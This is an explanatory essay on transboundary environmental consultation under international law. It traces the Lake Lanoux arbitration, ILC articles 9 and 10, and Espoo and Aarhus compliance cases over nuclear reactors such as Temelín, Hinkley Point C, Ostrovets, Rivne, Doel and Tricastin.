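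In 2012 Brigitte Artmann, a local politician from Bavaria, complained about plans for new reactors at Temelín, a Czech plant about 60 kilometres from the German border. The environmental assessment had begun in 2008, and Germans could send written comments. The formal hearing took place on 22 June 2012 in a sports hall in the Czech city of České Budějovice, according to the Czech Environment Ministry's minutes, *Protokoll der öffentlichen Anhörung zur Umweltverträglichkeitserklärung und Gutachten* (2012).

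The Committee tested for discrimination by asking whether Czechia had treated the German public less favourably than its own. But the Committee's main criticism concerned notice under article 6. Czechia had to make sure that people in Germany learned of the procedure, even if it relied on German authorities to publicise it. The parties endorsed the findings in 2017 and recommended that Czech authorities make the necessary efforts to notify people in affected countries effectively. This approach is sensible where States share responsibility for notice, because it prevents the State of origin from blaming its neighbour when nobody publishes it.

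The findings could not change the reactors, because the Czech utility ČEZ had cancelled the tender for them in 2014. Later practice at Temelín is mixed. In a letter about a small modular reactor planned there, the Czech Environment Ministry offered the project notice in Czech, German, Polish and English. The ministry's *Bekanntmachung der öffentlichen Anhörung zu den UVP-Unterlagen* announced in German a hearing on extending the plant's spent fuel store. But the hearing was again in České Budějovice, in person, at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday in February 2025, so Bavarians with jobs would have needed a day off to attend. The translations are also hard to attribute to the Committee, since the minutes of the 2012 hearing already exist in German.

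The second complaint concerned Hinkley Point C, two reactors in south-west England. Britain had decided that the project was unlikely to have significant effects abroad, so it did not notify Germany before granting planning consent on 19 March 2013. Germans could send comments to the British authorities, but only if they found out that the procedure existed. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament, complained that summer. According to the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention over Hinkley Point*, she argued that Britain had discriminated against Germans by giving them no opportunity to take part in the assessment.

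The Committee adopted its findings on 19 June 2017, according to a parliamentary answer published by Ireland's Oireachtas (2017). It concluded that Britain had not given the public concerned in Germany a reasonable chance to learn about the project and take part. It also recommended that, for ultrahazardous activities such as nuclear plants, authorities decide who is concerned based on how far the effects of an accident could reach, even if an accident is very unlikely.

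The English Court of Appeal had reached the opposite result about the same plant when, in 2014, it rejected a claim by An Taisce, an Irish conservation body, that Britain should have consulted the Irish public. The court accepted that the minister could treat a severe accident as too improbable to count as a likely effect, whereas the Committee started from the size of the accident. The Committee's approach makes more sense for the people who would be exposed, because the unlikely accident is their main reason for wanting a say. But it also means a government licensing a reactor may have to inform people more than 600 kilometres away.

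Construction at Hinkley had begun the year before the findings, and The Consultation Institute thought the findings were very unlikely to affect the project. In a letter of 28 July 2017, the UK government (2017) denied that it had broken the Espoo Convention but offered Germany environmental information on the plant, some of it newer than the 2013 decision. Kotting-Uhl's constituents could learn more about the reactors, but they could no longer influence the consent, which had been granted four years earlier.

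### Who should speak for people abroad?

People across the border have a good case for more than equal treatment. Residents near the reactor can comment at the hearing and then vote against the government that licensed it, whereas their neighbours abroad can only comment. Those neighbours can't always rely on their own government either, since it may want to buy the reactor's electricity, avoid a quarrel or protect its own nuclear industry. The two German complaints came from individual politicians, not the German government, and Germany itself faced a parallel case over its part in the Hinkley procedure.

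On the other hand, an elected government, unlike a campaign group, can be held to account for what it says. It can also weigh the reactor against everything else the two countries share, such as trade, rail links and flood control, and accept a risk in return for something its citizens value more. Thousands of identical letters may show only that one organisation is good at collecting signatures. If foreign residents could block a project, they would also have more power than the people living next to it, whose comments cannot block it.

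This is a strong argument against letting the foreign public decide, but a weak one against hearing its views. Governments are better at bargaining, but residents may know things their officials do not, such as which wells a village uses in a dry summer. The argument is also weaker when the affected state is not a democracy, because its government has no electoral mandate to accept a risk for its people. A reasonable reform would require the State of origin to translate the main documents and answer the principal foreign objections in writing, without changing who makes the decision, and would cost very little compared with a reactor.

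## Consulting the affected state, and why it has no veto

Once the affected state has replied to the notification, either state can ask for consultations on making the project safer. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead without the affected state's consent. This rule draws heavily on a 1957 arbitration over a lake in the Pyrenees, which France won against Spain.

### Lake Lanoux

The lake lies entirely in France and drains into the River Carol, which flows through France for about 25 kilometres before crossing into Spain. On the way it feeds a canal that belongs to the Spanish town of Puigcerdà, and Spanish farmers irrigate their land with its water.

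Électricité de France, the state power company, wanted to dam the lake and raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres. Instead of running into the Carol, the water would drop through turbines into the Ariège, a river on the Atlantic side of the mountains. A tunnel would carry an equal volume from the Ariège back to the Carol, above the intake of the Spanish canal. Spain would therefore receive as much water as before, though some of it would come from the Ariège.

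France and Spain had argued about the lake since 1917, and the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) records how France's offers grew. As late as 1953, France planned to return only as much water as Spanish users actually needed and to pay compensation. In 1954 it offered to return all the water it diverted. In 1955 it added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres a year, a joint supervisory commission, and access to the works for a Spanish consular official. In March 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish farmers and to keep a reserve for very dry years. The head of the Spanish delegation replied that Spain could not accept any diversion of the lake's water from its natural course, so there was no point in discussing volumes.

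France resumed construction that April and had largely finished the works by the time of the award, but it had not yet diverted any water.

Spain relied on an 1866 boundary treaty and its Additional Act. Article 11 of the Act required a state to give notice of planned works that might change a shared river, so that both sides could protect their interests. Spain argued that this implied a duty to reach agreement first, and that international law generally required the same. It also objected that France would be able to shut off a flow that had been natural.

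The tribunal found that no Spanish user would lose water. Spain had not claimed that the returned water would be polluted or warmer, or clearly asserted that the works were abnormally risky. The tribunal answered the fear that France might shut off the flow by saying that bad faith is not presumed in law, and that shutting it off would also dry out French farms along the Carol. It knew of no rule against a state putting itself in a position where it could break its promises and seriously injure a neighbour.

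The tribunal reasoned that if France needed Spain's agreement, Spain's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition" could stop France from acting on its own territory. Spain would then have a veto, and the tribunal would accept such a restriction on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence. It found no such evidence in custom. A first draft of the 1923 Geneva convention on hydroelectric power had made prior agreements compulsory, but the final text left each state free to build. The 1866 Act did not help Spain either, because the Act's separate duty to give notice would have been pointless if France had needed Spain's consent anyway.

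Spain's best argument was that in 1949 the two governments had agreed to leave the lake as it was until they jointly decided otherwise. The tribunal treated this as a temporary measure tied to a commission of engineers, which had achieved nothing. It reasoned that states often have to hold back during negotiations, and that they cannot be presumed to give up the right to act if the negotiations fail just because they do so.

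France still could not rely on its own opinion that the works were harmless, because Spain was the sole judge of Spanish interests and could insist on notice. France had to consider all the Spanish interests at stake, including those that no legal right protected. Beyond taking note of complaints, it had to seek to give those interests "every satisfaction compatible with the pursuit of its own interests". This duty continued after the talks broke down, even if Spain's intransigence was the cause.

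France met the standard because of the concessions it had made since 1917. It did not have to choose the plan that was best for both countries. Spain had proposed a scheme that kept the water in the Carol and, by Spanish calculations, differed from the French plan by only 10% in energy output. France considered the Spanish scheme much less valuable than its own. The tribunal did not decide whose assessment was right, because a state planning works must examine its neighbour's proposals but may prefer its own if it takes reasonable account of the neighbour's interests.

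Spain gained more from the talks than from the lawsuit. In July 1958 the two governments signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* on the lake, which made the main French offers binding. It provides for full return of the water, the 20 million cubic metre minimum, free access for a Spanish official, a supervisory commission with three members from each country, and arbitration of disputes. Under a 1970 amendment, the return flow begins each May, close to the seasonal arrangement Spain had refused to discuss in 1956.

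The award is weaker authority for a nuclear reactor than for a dam that returns all its water. The tribunal rejected a general rule of prior agreement in broad terms, but Spain faced no real loss, so the tribunal did not have to decide what a state must do before it builds something that could seriously injure its neighbour. Even France had argued only that it needed no consent if the project did not seriously prejudice Spain's interests.

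### How article 9 works

The International Law Commission nevertheless applied the same approach to hazardous activities. Under article 9 of the ILC articles, any state concerned can ask for consultations before the activity is authorised or while it is running, even if only because something in the notification is unclear.

The governments must agree at the start on a reasonable time frame. The article sets no default period, so they have to settle any disagreement about its length first. In November 1955, after 38 years of discussion about Lake Lanoux, France set a three-month limit on the last round of talks.

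If talks fail, the state of origin must still take its neighbour's interests into account, which the International Law Commission calls a measure of "self-regulation". For example, the reactor's government might license the plant over its neighbour's objection but require the stronger flood defences that the neighbour's engineers had asked for. The affected state keeps its other rights. It does not accept the project by taking part in the talks, and it can still sue over a breach of the duty of prevention or ask for fact-finding.

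The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability* (1996) contained an earlier version of article 9, which allowed the State of origin to proceed "at its own risk". The 2001 text omits those words, probably because it does not deal with compensation, whereas the 1996 draft did, on the principle that the victim should not bear the entire loss. Without them, article 9 does less to deter a State of origin from disregarding the affected State's concerns.

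### Signs of a sham consultation

Article 9 depends on good faith. The Commission quotes the Lake Lanoux tribunal as saying that consultations must be "genuine" and not "mere formalities". In the English report of the case, this sentence is part of the reporter's summary and not of the tribunal's reasoning, although the reasoning supports it. The tribunal's own list of misconduct is more useful, and the International Court of Justice has added to it. A consultation is suspect if a government:

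- breaks off the talks without justification (*Lake Lanoux*);
- delays them abnormally, or ignores a procedure that the two sides had agreed (*Lake Lanoux*);
- systematically refuses to consider the other side's proposals or interests, or does no more than record its complaints (*Lake Lanoux*);
- insists on its own position without contemplating any change to it (the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, 1969);
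- treats the talks as a formality to complete before doing what it had already planned (the same cases);
- authorises or builds the works while the negotiations are still going on (*Pulp Mills*).

The *North Sea* cases concerned the division of the seabed, but the Commission considers that the same standard of good faith applies to consultations about dangerous projects.

Both sides must meet this standard. In March 1956 Spain refused to discuss any diversion, which looks much like insisting on a position without contemplating change, although the tribunal did not accuse Spain of bad faith. A firm refusal does not prove that the consultation was a sham. A regulator may study a proposal to move the reactor, find that the other site lies on a geological fault, and reject the proposal in good faith.

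Governments should therefore keep a careful record of the talks. The Arbitral Tribunal judged France by the course of the negotiations, including what each side had asked for and was prepared to give up. A State of origin is in a much better position if its record includes revised designs and not only a list of meetings.

### What the governments have to weigh

Article 9 asks the governments to look for a solution based on an "equitable balance of interests". Pemmaraju traces this idea to Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first Special Rapporteur, who wanted to reconcile a state's freedom to act with its duty not to injure others. Article 10 lists six factors:

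1. The degree of risk, and whether anyone can prevent, reduce or repair the harm. A large risk of flooding that a wall would remove may matter less than a small risk that nobody can reduce.
2. The importance of the activity to the State of origin, compared with the potential harm to its neighbour. The Commission cites a German court that had to decide a dispute between Württemberg, Prussia and Baden over the Danube in 1927. The court compared the injury to one side with the advantage to the other instead of looking at the injury alone.
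3. The risk to the environment, and whether anyone can prevent the damage or restore what is lost. Here the Commission refers to the precautionary principle and expects states to review their precautions as science advances.
4. Who is willing to pay for prevention. The operator or the State of origin pays for the measures that the duty of prevention requires in any case. If the neighbour wants more protection than that, an offer to share the cost makes its request harder to refuse.
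5. Whether the activity would remain economically viable after paying for prevention, and whether the State of origin could carry it out elsewhere, by other means or not at all. A factory might use a less dangerous chemical, or a utility might build wind turbines instead of a reactor.
6. The standards that the neighbour applies to similar activities, and those that apply in other regions or internationally. A country that runs reactors without a certain filter cannot easily demand one across the border. But a rich State of origin with strict laws may have to meet its own higher standard.

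The fourth factor is the most awkward, because the polluter-pays principle suggests that a victim should not have to pay for its own protection. Affected states have nonetheless agreed to do so. The Commission cites the 1976 convention on French salt discharges into the Rhine as an example of an equitable solution, and the Netherlands, the country furthest downstream, paid part of the cost.

The list is open and the Commission gives no factor priority, so two governments can accept all six and still reach opposite conclusions. The list is most useful for showing which factors a government has left out. For example, a State of origin that refuses to discuss another site is ignoring the fifth factor.

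### A free hand, a veto and balancing

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the state of origin and would cause its neighbour a loss of 30. A safeguard costing 10 would reduce that loss to 5, a saving of 25, so it is worth having. The table shows what each state ends up with under different rules.

| Rule and outcome | State of origin | Neighbour | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand, no safeguard | 100 | −30 | 70 |
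| Free hand, neighbour pays 15 for the safeguard | 105 | −20 | 85 |
| Veto, talks fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, neighbour consents to the project with the safeguard in return for 40 | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Balancing, State of origin pays for the safeguard | 90 | −5 | 85 |

If the two states strike a bargain, they reach the best total of 85 under any of the rules. The rules differ in who pays and in what happens when bargaining fails. If the State of origin has a free hand, the neighbour has to pay for its own protection or suffer the full loss. If the neighbour has a veto, it can demand almost the entire value of the project, and if it asks for more than 90, the project does not go ahead. Under balancing, the states reach 85 without any payment between them, provided that the State of origin weighs the interests honestly. The State of origin could also compensate the neighbour for the remaining loss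 of 5 and still have 85.

Now suppose that the neighbour would lose 120 and that no safeguard exists. The project would leave the two countries together 20 worse off. A State of origin that is free to ignore the neighbour's loss builds it anyway, because it gains 100. A veto stops the project, because the neighbour would want at least 120 for its consent, which is more than the State of origin would gain. Balancing also stops it if the State of origin estimates the loss correctly. But if its officials put the neighbour's loss at 80, they will find a net gain of 20 and license the project. In this case the veto is safer, because the neighbour, which would bear the loss, decides how much it matters.

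A duty to pay compensation could have a similar effect. A State of origin that had to pay the full 120 would not build. But partial compensation may not be enough. If the State had to pay only 70% of the loss, or 84, it would still gain 16. The principle in the 1996 draft, that the victim should not bear the *entire* loss, would have allowed this result.

Vetoes become much harder to defend when many States hold them. Suppose the first project, with its safeguard, causes the same remaining loss of 5, but the loss is divided equally among twenty neighbours, so that each loses 0.25. If each has a veto and asks for 5 in return for its consent, the demands add up to 100. The project is worth only 90 to the State of origin, so it fails, although it would have left the countries 85 better off in total. This can happen without any neighbour being especially greedy. Even if nobody asks for money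 and each neighbour is 95% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty agree is only about 36%.

If twenty states each have a veto, any one of them can stop a project, whether it is good or bad.

These figures leave out most of what makes real cases difficult. The losses in them are known amounts, while a reactor creates a small chance of an enormous loss. The figures also depend on both countries measuring the loss in the same currency and agreeing on the amount.

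### The case for a veto

The tribunal's sovereignty argument is persuasive for Lake Lanoux, where France wanted to use its own lake and would return all the water, but less so for a dangerous plant. If an accident made a valley across the border uninhabitable, the neighbour would lose the use of its own territory without having agreed to the risk. Both states can then invoke sovereignty, so the principle alone cannot settle which of them should give way.

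A better objection to a veto is that a state could refuse in bad faith. A government might block its neighbour's power plant to keep selling electricity there, or use its consent to win concessions in an unrelated border dispute. Allowing only reasonable refusals would require someone to decide what is reasonable, and a tribunal would then have to rule on every contested factory. The Arbitral Tribunal found no support in practice for sending all such disputes to a third party. A few treaties do require consent, mainly for hazardous exports, but they give the decision to the country that receives the goods.

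The main weakness of the no-veto rule is that the state of origin judges its own case. It receives the electricity, jobs and tax revenue, it decides how much weight to give each factor, and article 9 does not require it to explain that weighing. Article 6 of the Espoo Convention goes further. It requires the state of origin to take due account of the assessment, the comments from both countries and the outcome of the consultations in its final decision, and to send the affected state that decision with its reasons. If important new information about the cross-border impact emerges before work begins, either state can request consultations on whether to revise the decision.

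A duty to give reasons makes a bad decision easier to challenge, though it does not prevent one. If the neighbour proposed a second cooling system and the decision does not mention it, the neighbour can complain that the State of origin did not take due account of its comments. If the decision rejects the proposal on grounds of cost, the neighbour can check the figures. But if the reasons are carefully written, it will be difficult to show that the government made its choice long before writing them.

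The fact-finding commission of article 19 adds some outside scrutiny, and neither state can block it by refusing to take part. If the members do not agree on a chair within three months, either state can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If a state fails to name its own member in that time, the Secretary-General can appoint a one-person commission. Such commissions can usually hear witnesses and visit the site.

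A fact-finding commission would be very useful if the officials in the example had put their neighbour's loss at 80 when it was 120. But the procedure is slow, article 19 does not stop construction in the meantime, and the states may give the commission's findings whatever weight they think appropriate. The commission also cannot help two governments that agree on the chance of an accident but disagree about whether the electricity is worth the risk.

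Article 10 also seems to be written for harm that someone can measure and repair. It refers to the means of "repairing the harm" and "restoring the environment", which suits a polluted river or a flooded field. It offers much less guidance on a disaster that would kill a large part of the neighbour's population. No amount of electricity is clearly a fair exchange for those deaths, and if the survivors have no functioning state, nobody will be left to claim compensation.

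The Commission's best reply is that the duty of prevention in article 3 applies whatever happens in the consultations. A State of origin cannot escape it by saying that it held talks and weighed the factors. In the second example, the project was certain to cost the neighbour 120, so a government that authorised it would find it very hard to argue that it had taken all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm.

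The reply works less well for unlikely disasters. Because article 3 requires only due diligence, a State of origin that regulates its reactor well may lawfully impose a small risk of irreparable harm on people who refused it. The case for requiring consent is strongest for such risks, but they may also threaten dozens of countries at once, and if each had a veto, any one of them could stop the project. An independent body that could suspend a project while it examined the risk would avoid both problems. The ILC articles do not create one, and governments that would not accept compulsory dispute settlement in 2001 would have been unlikely to accept such a body.

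## Disputes over nuclear power plants under the Espoo Convention

Much of the Espoo Convention's compliance work concerns nuclear reactors. Governments hundreds of kilometres from a reactor know that fallout from a severe accident could reach them, even if the government that licenses it may believe such an accident will never happen. *Nuclear Power Plants Lifetime Extension* (Mraz, 2022) reports that complaints about 55 reactors at 16 sites were active under the convention in 2020.

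### How the Implementation Committee handles a case

A government that thinks another party has broken the convention can make a formal submission to the Implementation Committee, as Romania did over the Bystroe Canal. Campaign groups cannot make submissions, but the Committee now acts on information they send it.

The Committee first gathers information. One member takes charge of the file, and the chair writes to the government concerned and sometimes asks its neighbours what they have received. The Committee opens a case on its own initiative only if the answers leave it with a "profound suspicion" that the state has not complied. It then invites the government to a hearing, drafts findings and recommendations, and considers the government's comments before finalising them. The process can take years. In a case about Belarus's legislation, UNECE records that the Committee asked its first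 questions in September 2017 and sent Belarus a draft in July 2023, giving it about a month to reply.

Governments nominate the Committee's members, who stay out of discussions about their own country. The Committee debates cases in private. Eight members attended the September 2023 session on France's reactors. Four came from countries with working nuclear plants (Finland, Hungary, Slovakia and Sweden) and four from countries without any (Austria, Azerbaijan, Germany and Luxembourg), so France could not easily claim that opponents of nuclear power had a majority.

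The Committee can find that a state has breached particular articles and recommend what it should do next. Its findings become a decision only if the Meeting of the Parties adopts them by consensus or, if consensus fails, by a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting. The Council of the European Union noted after a session in February 2019 that the parties regard adopted decisions as binding on all of them.

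The voting rule gives the EU's members great influence. The convention has 44 parties besides the EU, and 27 of them are EU member states. If all 44 voted, a decision would need 33 votes and any 12 states could block it. Voting together, the EU's members could therefore block any decision, but they would need six more votes to adopt one.

### Ostrovets

Belarus began building its two reactors at Ostrovets, near Vilnius, in 2013. Lithuania complained that Belarus had chosen the site before finishing the cross-border assessment and had never properly justified the choice. Lithuania warned other EU governments in a note that a severe accident could affect up to a third of its population (Council of the European Union, *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties*, 2018).

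The parties decided in 2014 that Belarus had violated four articles of the convention, as the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Ostrovets in the focus of the Meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties* reports. The Committee then examined the choice of site more closely and concluded that the assessment mentioned alternative locations and selection criteria but did not give enough information to justify choosing Ostrovets, as quoted in Charter97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*. It found breaches of the articles on the content of the assessment, consultation about alternatives and the final decision. The parties adopted this finding by vote in February 2019.

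The Belarusian Foreign Ministry (2019) objected that the Committee had not explained what information was missing, that the convention contains no test of "sufficient" information, and that Belarus had had no proper chance to comment. If the Committee gave no explanation, Belarus had reason to complain, because a state cannot supply missing information that nobody has identified. But the argument about sufficiency is unconvincing, because it would allow a state to comply by naming three sites and announcing which one it had picked. Lithuania could not have argued for a safer site without knowing why Belarus preferred the one it chose.

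Lithuania had also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, to review the site in full. Belarus invited a mission in 2017 but, according to Lithuania, excluded population density, earthquakes and the suitability of the ground from the mission's review. An outside opinion on those subjects could have helped most to settle the dispute over the site.

The plant still went into operation, with its first reactor joining the grid in November 2020 and its second in May 2023, according to Interfax's *Литва потребовала в Совете ЕС по окружающей среде приостановить работу БелАЭС*. In December 2020, the parties confirmed that Belarus had failed to comply, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*. They did so again in December 2023, this time unanimously, as the Lithuanian Environment Ministry's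 *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023) reports, although they left other business unfinished.

Lithuania also cited the breach found in the 2019 decision to defend its refusal to buy the plant's electricity, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019). The decision let Lithuania present this policy as a response to a breach of international law and not just as hostility to its neighbour, although it did not order a boycott.

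Belarus has since announced plans for a third reactor. In March 2026 Lithuania's environment minister demanded that Belarus suspend both the expansion and the existing plant until their safety had been independently assessed and Belarus had met its obligations, including those under the Espoo Convention. Interfax also reports that Belarus told Lithuania in December 2025 about a planned radioactive waste site, with a region on the Lithuanian border as one possible location. If the choice is still open, Lithuania learned of the project early enough to argue for another location.

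### Hinkley Point C

The British dispute was about notification. Seman (2017), writing as a campaigner for the environmental network Bankwatch, summarises the Committee's finding in *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* as a failure to notify all potentially affected parties in good time.

The Committee applied its usual test, under which a state must notify its neighbours unless it can exclude a significant impact. Britain had assumed that a low probability was reason enough not to notify. By that reasoning, almost no reactor would require notification, even though Appendix I of the convention lists nuclear power stations.

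Under the Committee's test, a government may have to notify a great many countries. This is a small burden compared with the rest of the procedure, and a country that is not worried can decline to take part. The Netherlands showed that this is manageable when it consulted ten potentially affected parties on the scope of the assessment for running its Borssele reactor beyond 2033.

The parties adopted the decision against Britain in February 2019, by the same kind of vote as on Ostrovets. The EU and its members supported the decision, although Britain was still a member. It did not stop construction, which was already under way.

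### Rivne and longer operating lives

Ukraine's dispute raised the harder legal question of whether letting an old reactor run for longer counts as a "major change". The convention covers new reactors, and it covers major changes to existing ones if an authority has to approve the changes. But a government may extend a reactor's life without changing much about it. Many European reactors are older than the convention, so if an extension is not a major change, neighbouring states may never receive a cross-border assessment of those reactors.

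The question has become more pressing because operators often find it cheaper to keep an old reactor than to build a new one, as RAC, a Ukrainian environmental organisation, points out. Joint Project (2023), a network of anti-nuclear groups and researchers, distinguishes the physical wear of an old reactor's parts from the obsolescence of its design. A utility can often replace worn pumps, but it may be unable to move safety systems as far apart as designers would now require.

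Ukraine allowed the two oldest reactors at its Rivne plant to run past their expiry date without consulting its neighbours. A local group, EcoClub Rivne, took the matter to the Committee. According to The Ecologist's *Europe's ageing nuclear reactors will have to undergo environmental assessments*, the Committee concluded that extending a reactor's life is a major change even if it involves no building work.

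Seman reports that when the finding reached the Meeting of the Parties in 2014, governments replaced the general rule with text that applied only to Rivne. This left Ukraine in breach, but another government with reactors of the same age could still argue that the convention did not cover them.

Ukraine began an assessment for the two reactors in 2017, years after it had decided to keep them running. In August 2023 Austria told Ukraine that it considered the consultations incomplete because it had not received a final decision. The Committee welcomed what Ukraine had done but found that it had still not met all the requirements.

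Mraz lists the lifetime-extension assessments that European countries had started or finished by 2022. They cover twenty reactors, eleven of them in Ukraine. About 120 reactors in Europe were more than thirty years old at the time. Not all of these needed an extension yet, but the gap suggests that few governments had voluntarily followed the Committee's broad interpretation.

### The Minsk meeting of 2017

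The findings on Ostrovets, Hinkley Point C and Ukraine's reactors were on the agenda when the parties met in Minsk from 13 to 16 June 2017, but the parties adopted none of them.

Seman blames the European Union. She says that EU members with nuclear industries did not want findings that could become precedents for their own plants, and that the EU spent much of the meeting in private coordination sessions while everyone else waited. She counted 93 ageing reactors in Europe due for extensions over the following ten years.

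Governments gave less dramatic accounts. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry wrote of "intense and difficult discussions" and stressed that the 2014 decision against Belarus remained valid. On Belarusian television, Rabchinskaya described the result as postponing the dispute with Lithuania to a later meeting in Geneva. These accounts allowed Lithuania to say that it had lost nothing and Belarus to say that nobody had condemned it.

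After the Geneva meeting in February 2019, the EU explained its position, at least in part, in a note. It said it had proposed amendments so that the decisions would reflect "the letter and the spirit of the Convention", and that interpretations of the treaty by the convention's bodies can affect the meaning of the EU's own directive on impact assessment. A broad finding against Ukraine could therefore have had legal consequences for reactors in France or Spain.

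This partly supports Seman, because it gives EU governments the motive she suspected. But a government that wants careful wording in a text that will bind it is not necessarily trying to protect anyone, and in 2019 the EU voted for the decisions against both Belarus and Britain. Her fear that the EU would bury the findings was too pessimistic, but the delay lasted twenty months, and Belarus kept building throughout.

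### Doel and the 2020 guidance

In July 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a similar question about Doel 1 and 2, two Belgian reactors close to the Dutch border. Belgium had passed a law in 2015 that let them run ten years longer than an earlier law allowed, and the operator planned upgrades costing about €700 million. Nobody had assessed the environmental effects beforehand. The Court held that the extension and the upgrades formed a single project, and that Belgium should have assessed its effects, including those in the Netherlands, before passing the law.

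The Court relied on EU law, not the Espoo Convention, and was more cautious than the Committee had been over Rivne. Under the EU directive, a "project" involves construction or other physical intervention, so Belgium lost partly because of the upgrades. The judgment does not clearly cover an extension without any works, though in practice few operators could run a forty-year-old reactor for another decade without spending heavily on it.

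Belgium had argued that it needed the electricity. The Court accepted that a government could skip the ordinary assessment for this reason, but only if a shortage was reasonably probable and the project was too urgent to wait. The government would still have its duties towards neighbouring states. The Court also allowed national judges to keep an unlawful extension in force for a time if closing the reactors would create a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply. In March 2020 Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law but kept its effects until the end of 2022, so that the government could carry out the missing assessment. The reactors kept running until 2025, when the ten-year extension ended.

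Meanwhile, the parties to the Espoo Convention were trying to agree on a general approach. In 2017 they had set up a working group led by Britain and Germany, according to the Ecologic Institute, a think tank that advised the German government. They adopted the group's guidance in December 2020. The guidance is not binding (Italy's Practice, *The lifetime extension of French nuclear power plants*, 2022), but the Committee uses it to interpret the convention.

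The guidance relies on a common understanding of what a lifetime extension is, whether or not the reactor has an official expiry date, and gives a non-exhaustive list of typical situations. One is a periodic safety review near the end of the reactor's expected lifetime that helps the authorities decide whether it should continue operating. Where there is an extension, the Committee also asks whether it is a major change and whether it could have a significant effect abroad.

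The Committee does not always find a breach, and in 2023 it closed the case on the Dutch reactor at Borssele without finding one. The Dutch authorities had extended the reactor's design life in 2013, which the Committee agreed was a lifetime extension. The Dutch authorities had notified the neighbouring Belgian region of Flanders, but not the national governments of Belgium and Germany. However, Germany had heard about the procedure through a joint body in September 2012, and it told the Committee that it did not think the convention's rule for states that have not been notified applied. A neighbour that knows about a project and does not object may therefore weaken any later complaint.

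### The French reactors

France is the largest test of the guidance. Greenpeace France (2023) points out that the country has 56 reactors at 18 sites, far more than the Committee had dealt with in any earlier case. Thirty-two of them are of the oldest type in service, with a capacity of about 900 megawatts each. World Nuclear News reported that Tricastin 1, in southern France, was the first reactor in the country allowed to run beyond forty years.

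The French regulator set general conditions for all 32 reactors in February 2021 and made its decisions on Tricastin 1 in June and July 2023. France did not notify other countries. It argued that French law has no concept of a design life or a lifetime extension, since a reactor may operate as long as it passes a safety review every ten years. It also argued that the modifications had no effects abroad.

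The Committee answered France's argument about design life by citing a public letter from the French regulator. The regulator had written that the designers assumed a service life of forty years, and that operating for longer would require new studies or new equipment. The Committee concluded that this review mattered more than earlier ones because it was the basis for letting the reactor run beyond forty years.

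The Committee also had to show that the extension was a major change. It cited the cost, which the operator put at an average of €235 million per reactor, or about €7.5 billion if that average holds for all 32. It also noted that the regulator expected "very significant" safety improvements, including smaller releases of radiation if the core melted.

France could object that it had made the reactor safer and that the Committee was unfairly treating the improvement as a reason for suspicion. Whether the upgraded reactor reduces the risk to neighbours depends on whether the old one would otherwise have kept running or closed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the upgrades halve the chance of a severe accident from 1 in 50,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. If the reactor would otherwise have closed, running it for ten more years still adds about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident. For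 all 32 reactors, the added chance would be about 1 in 300, assuming they are identical and independent. A neighbour may therefore worry about a programme of extensions even if it finds the risk from any one reactor acceptable.

France's weakest point was its treatment of Italy. On 14 January 2021 the Italian environment ministry wrote to France that Italy considered itself affected and wanted to take part. The Committee found no sign that France had replied. Article 3(7) of the convention is meant for this kind of disagreement, and it requires a government to discuss the matter even if it is certain its neighbour is wrong. The Committee had also reminded France in February 2022 that it thought lifetime extensions could have effects abroad.

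In September 2023 the Committee recorded a profound suspicion that France had breached its duties to notify, discuss and assess. It opened a case on Tricastin 1 and invited France to a hearing in June 2024.

The Committee met again from 30 September to 2 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *63rd session of the Implementation Committee under the Espoo Convention* (2025). Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) reports that the Committee found France in non-compliance that November. When the Committee next met, in February 2026, only the Meeting of the Parties could turn this finding into a decision.

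France had already begun to change its practice. Joint Project's *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026) lists six reactors that had gone through an impact assessment by June 2026. France notified Austria about Tricastin 3 and 4, and Austria took part (Environment Agency Austria, *Tricastin 3&4 LTO*, 2026). France also notified Austria about two reactors at Dampierre, south of Paris. According to Environment Agency Austria (2026), Austria took part because nobody can exclude significant effects from an accident. France described the procedure as a consultation on a safety review and Austria called it a lifetime extension, but Austria was able to comment regardless.

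Joint Project complains that France's assessments omit alternatives, such as other ways of producing electricity, and a long-term forecast of electricity demand. If that is correct, France has gone from no assessment to an incomplete one, and it may face the same objection as Belarus did over Ostrovets. Joint Project also wants calculations for the largest release of radiation with a nonzero probability, with maps covering all of Europe. Since almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, a regulator would struggle to decide which releases to exclude. It would be better to request calculations for a severe accident with a stated probability, so that experts abroad could test both the probability and the size of the release.

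In July 2025 the French regulator, now called ASNR, set the conditions under which twenty larger reactors may run for up to fifty years. More decisions are coming, as the oldest of the 900-megawatt reactors is due to shut down for its next ten-yearly inspection in 2029.

### The Geneva meeting of December 2026

The finding against France was due for confirmation at the parties' meeting in Geneva from 1 to 4 December 2026. A week earlier, environmental groups from Germany, Switzerland and Luxembourg warned that France intended to block it, in a press release included in nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026). The groups oppose nuclear power and were trying to influence the vote, so their account of France's plans calls for some caution.

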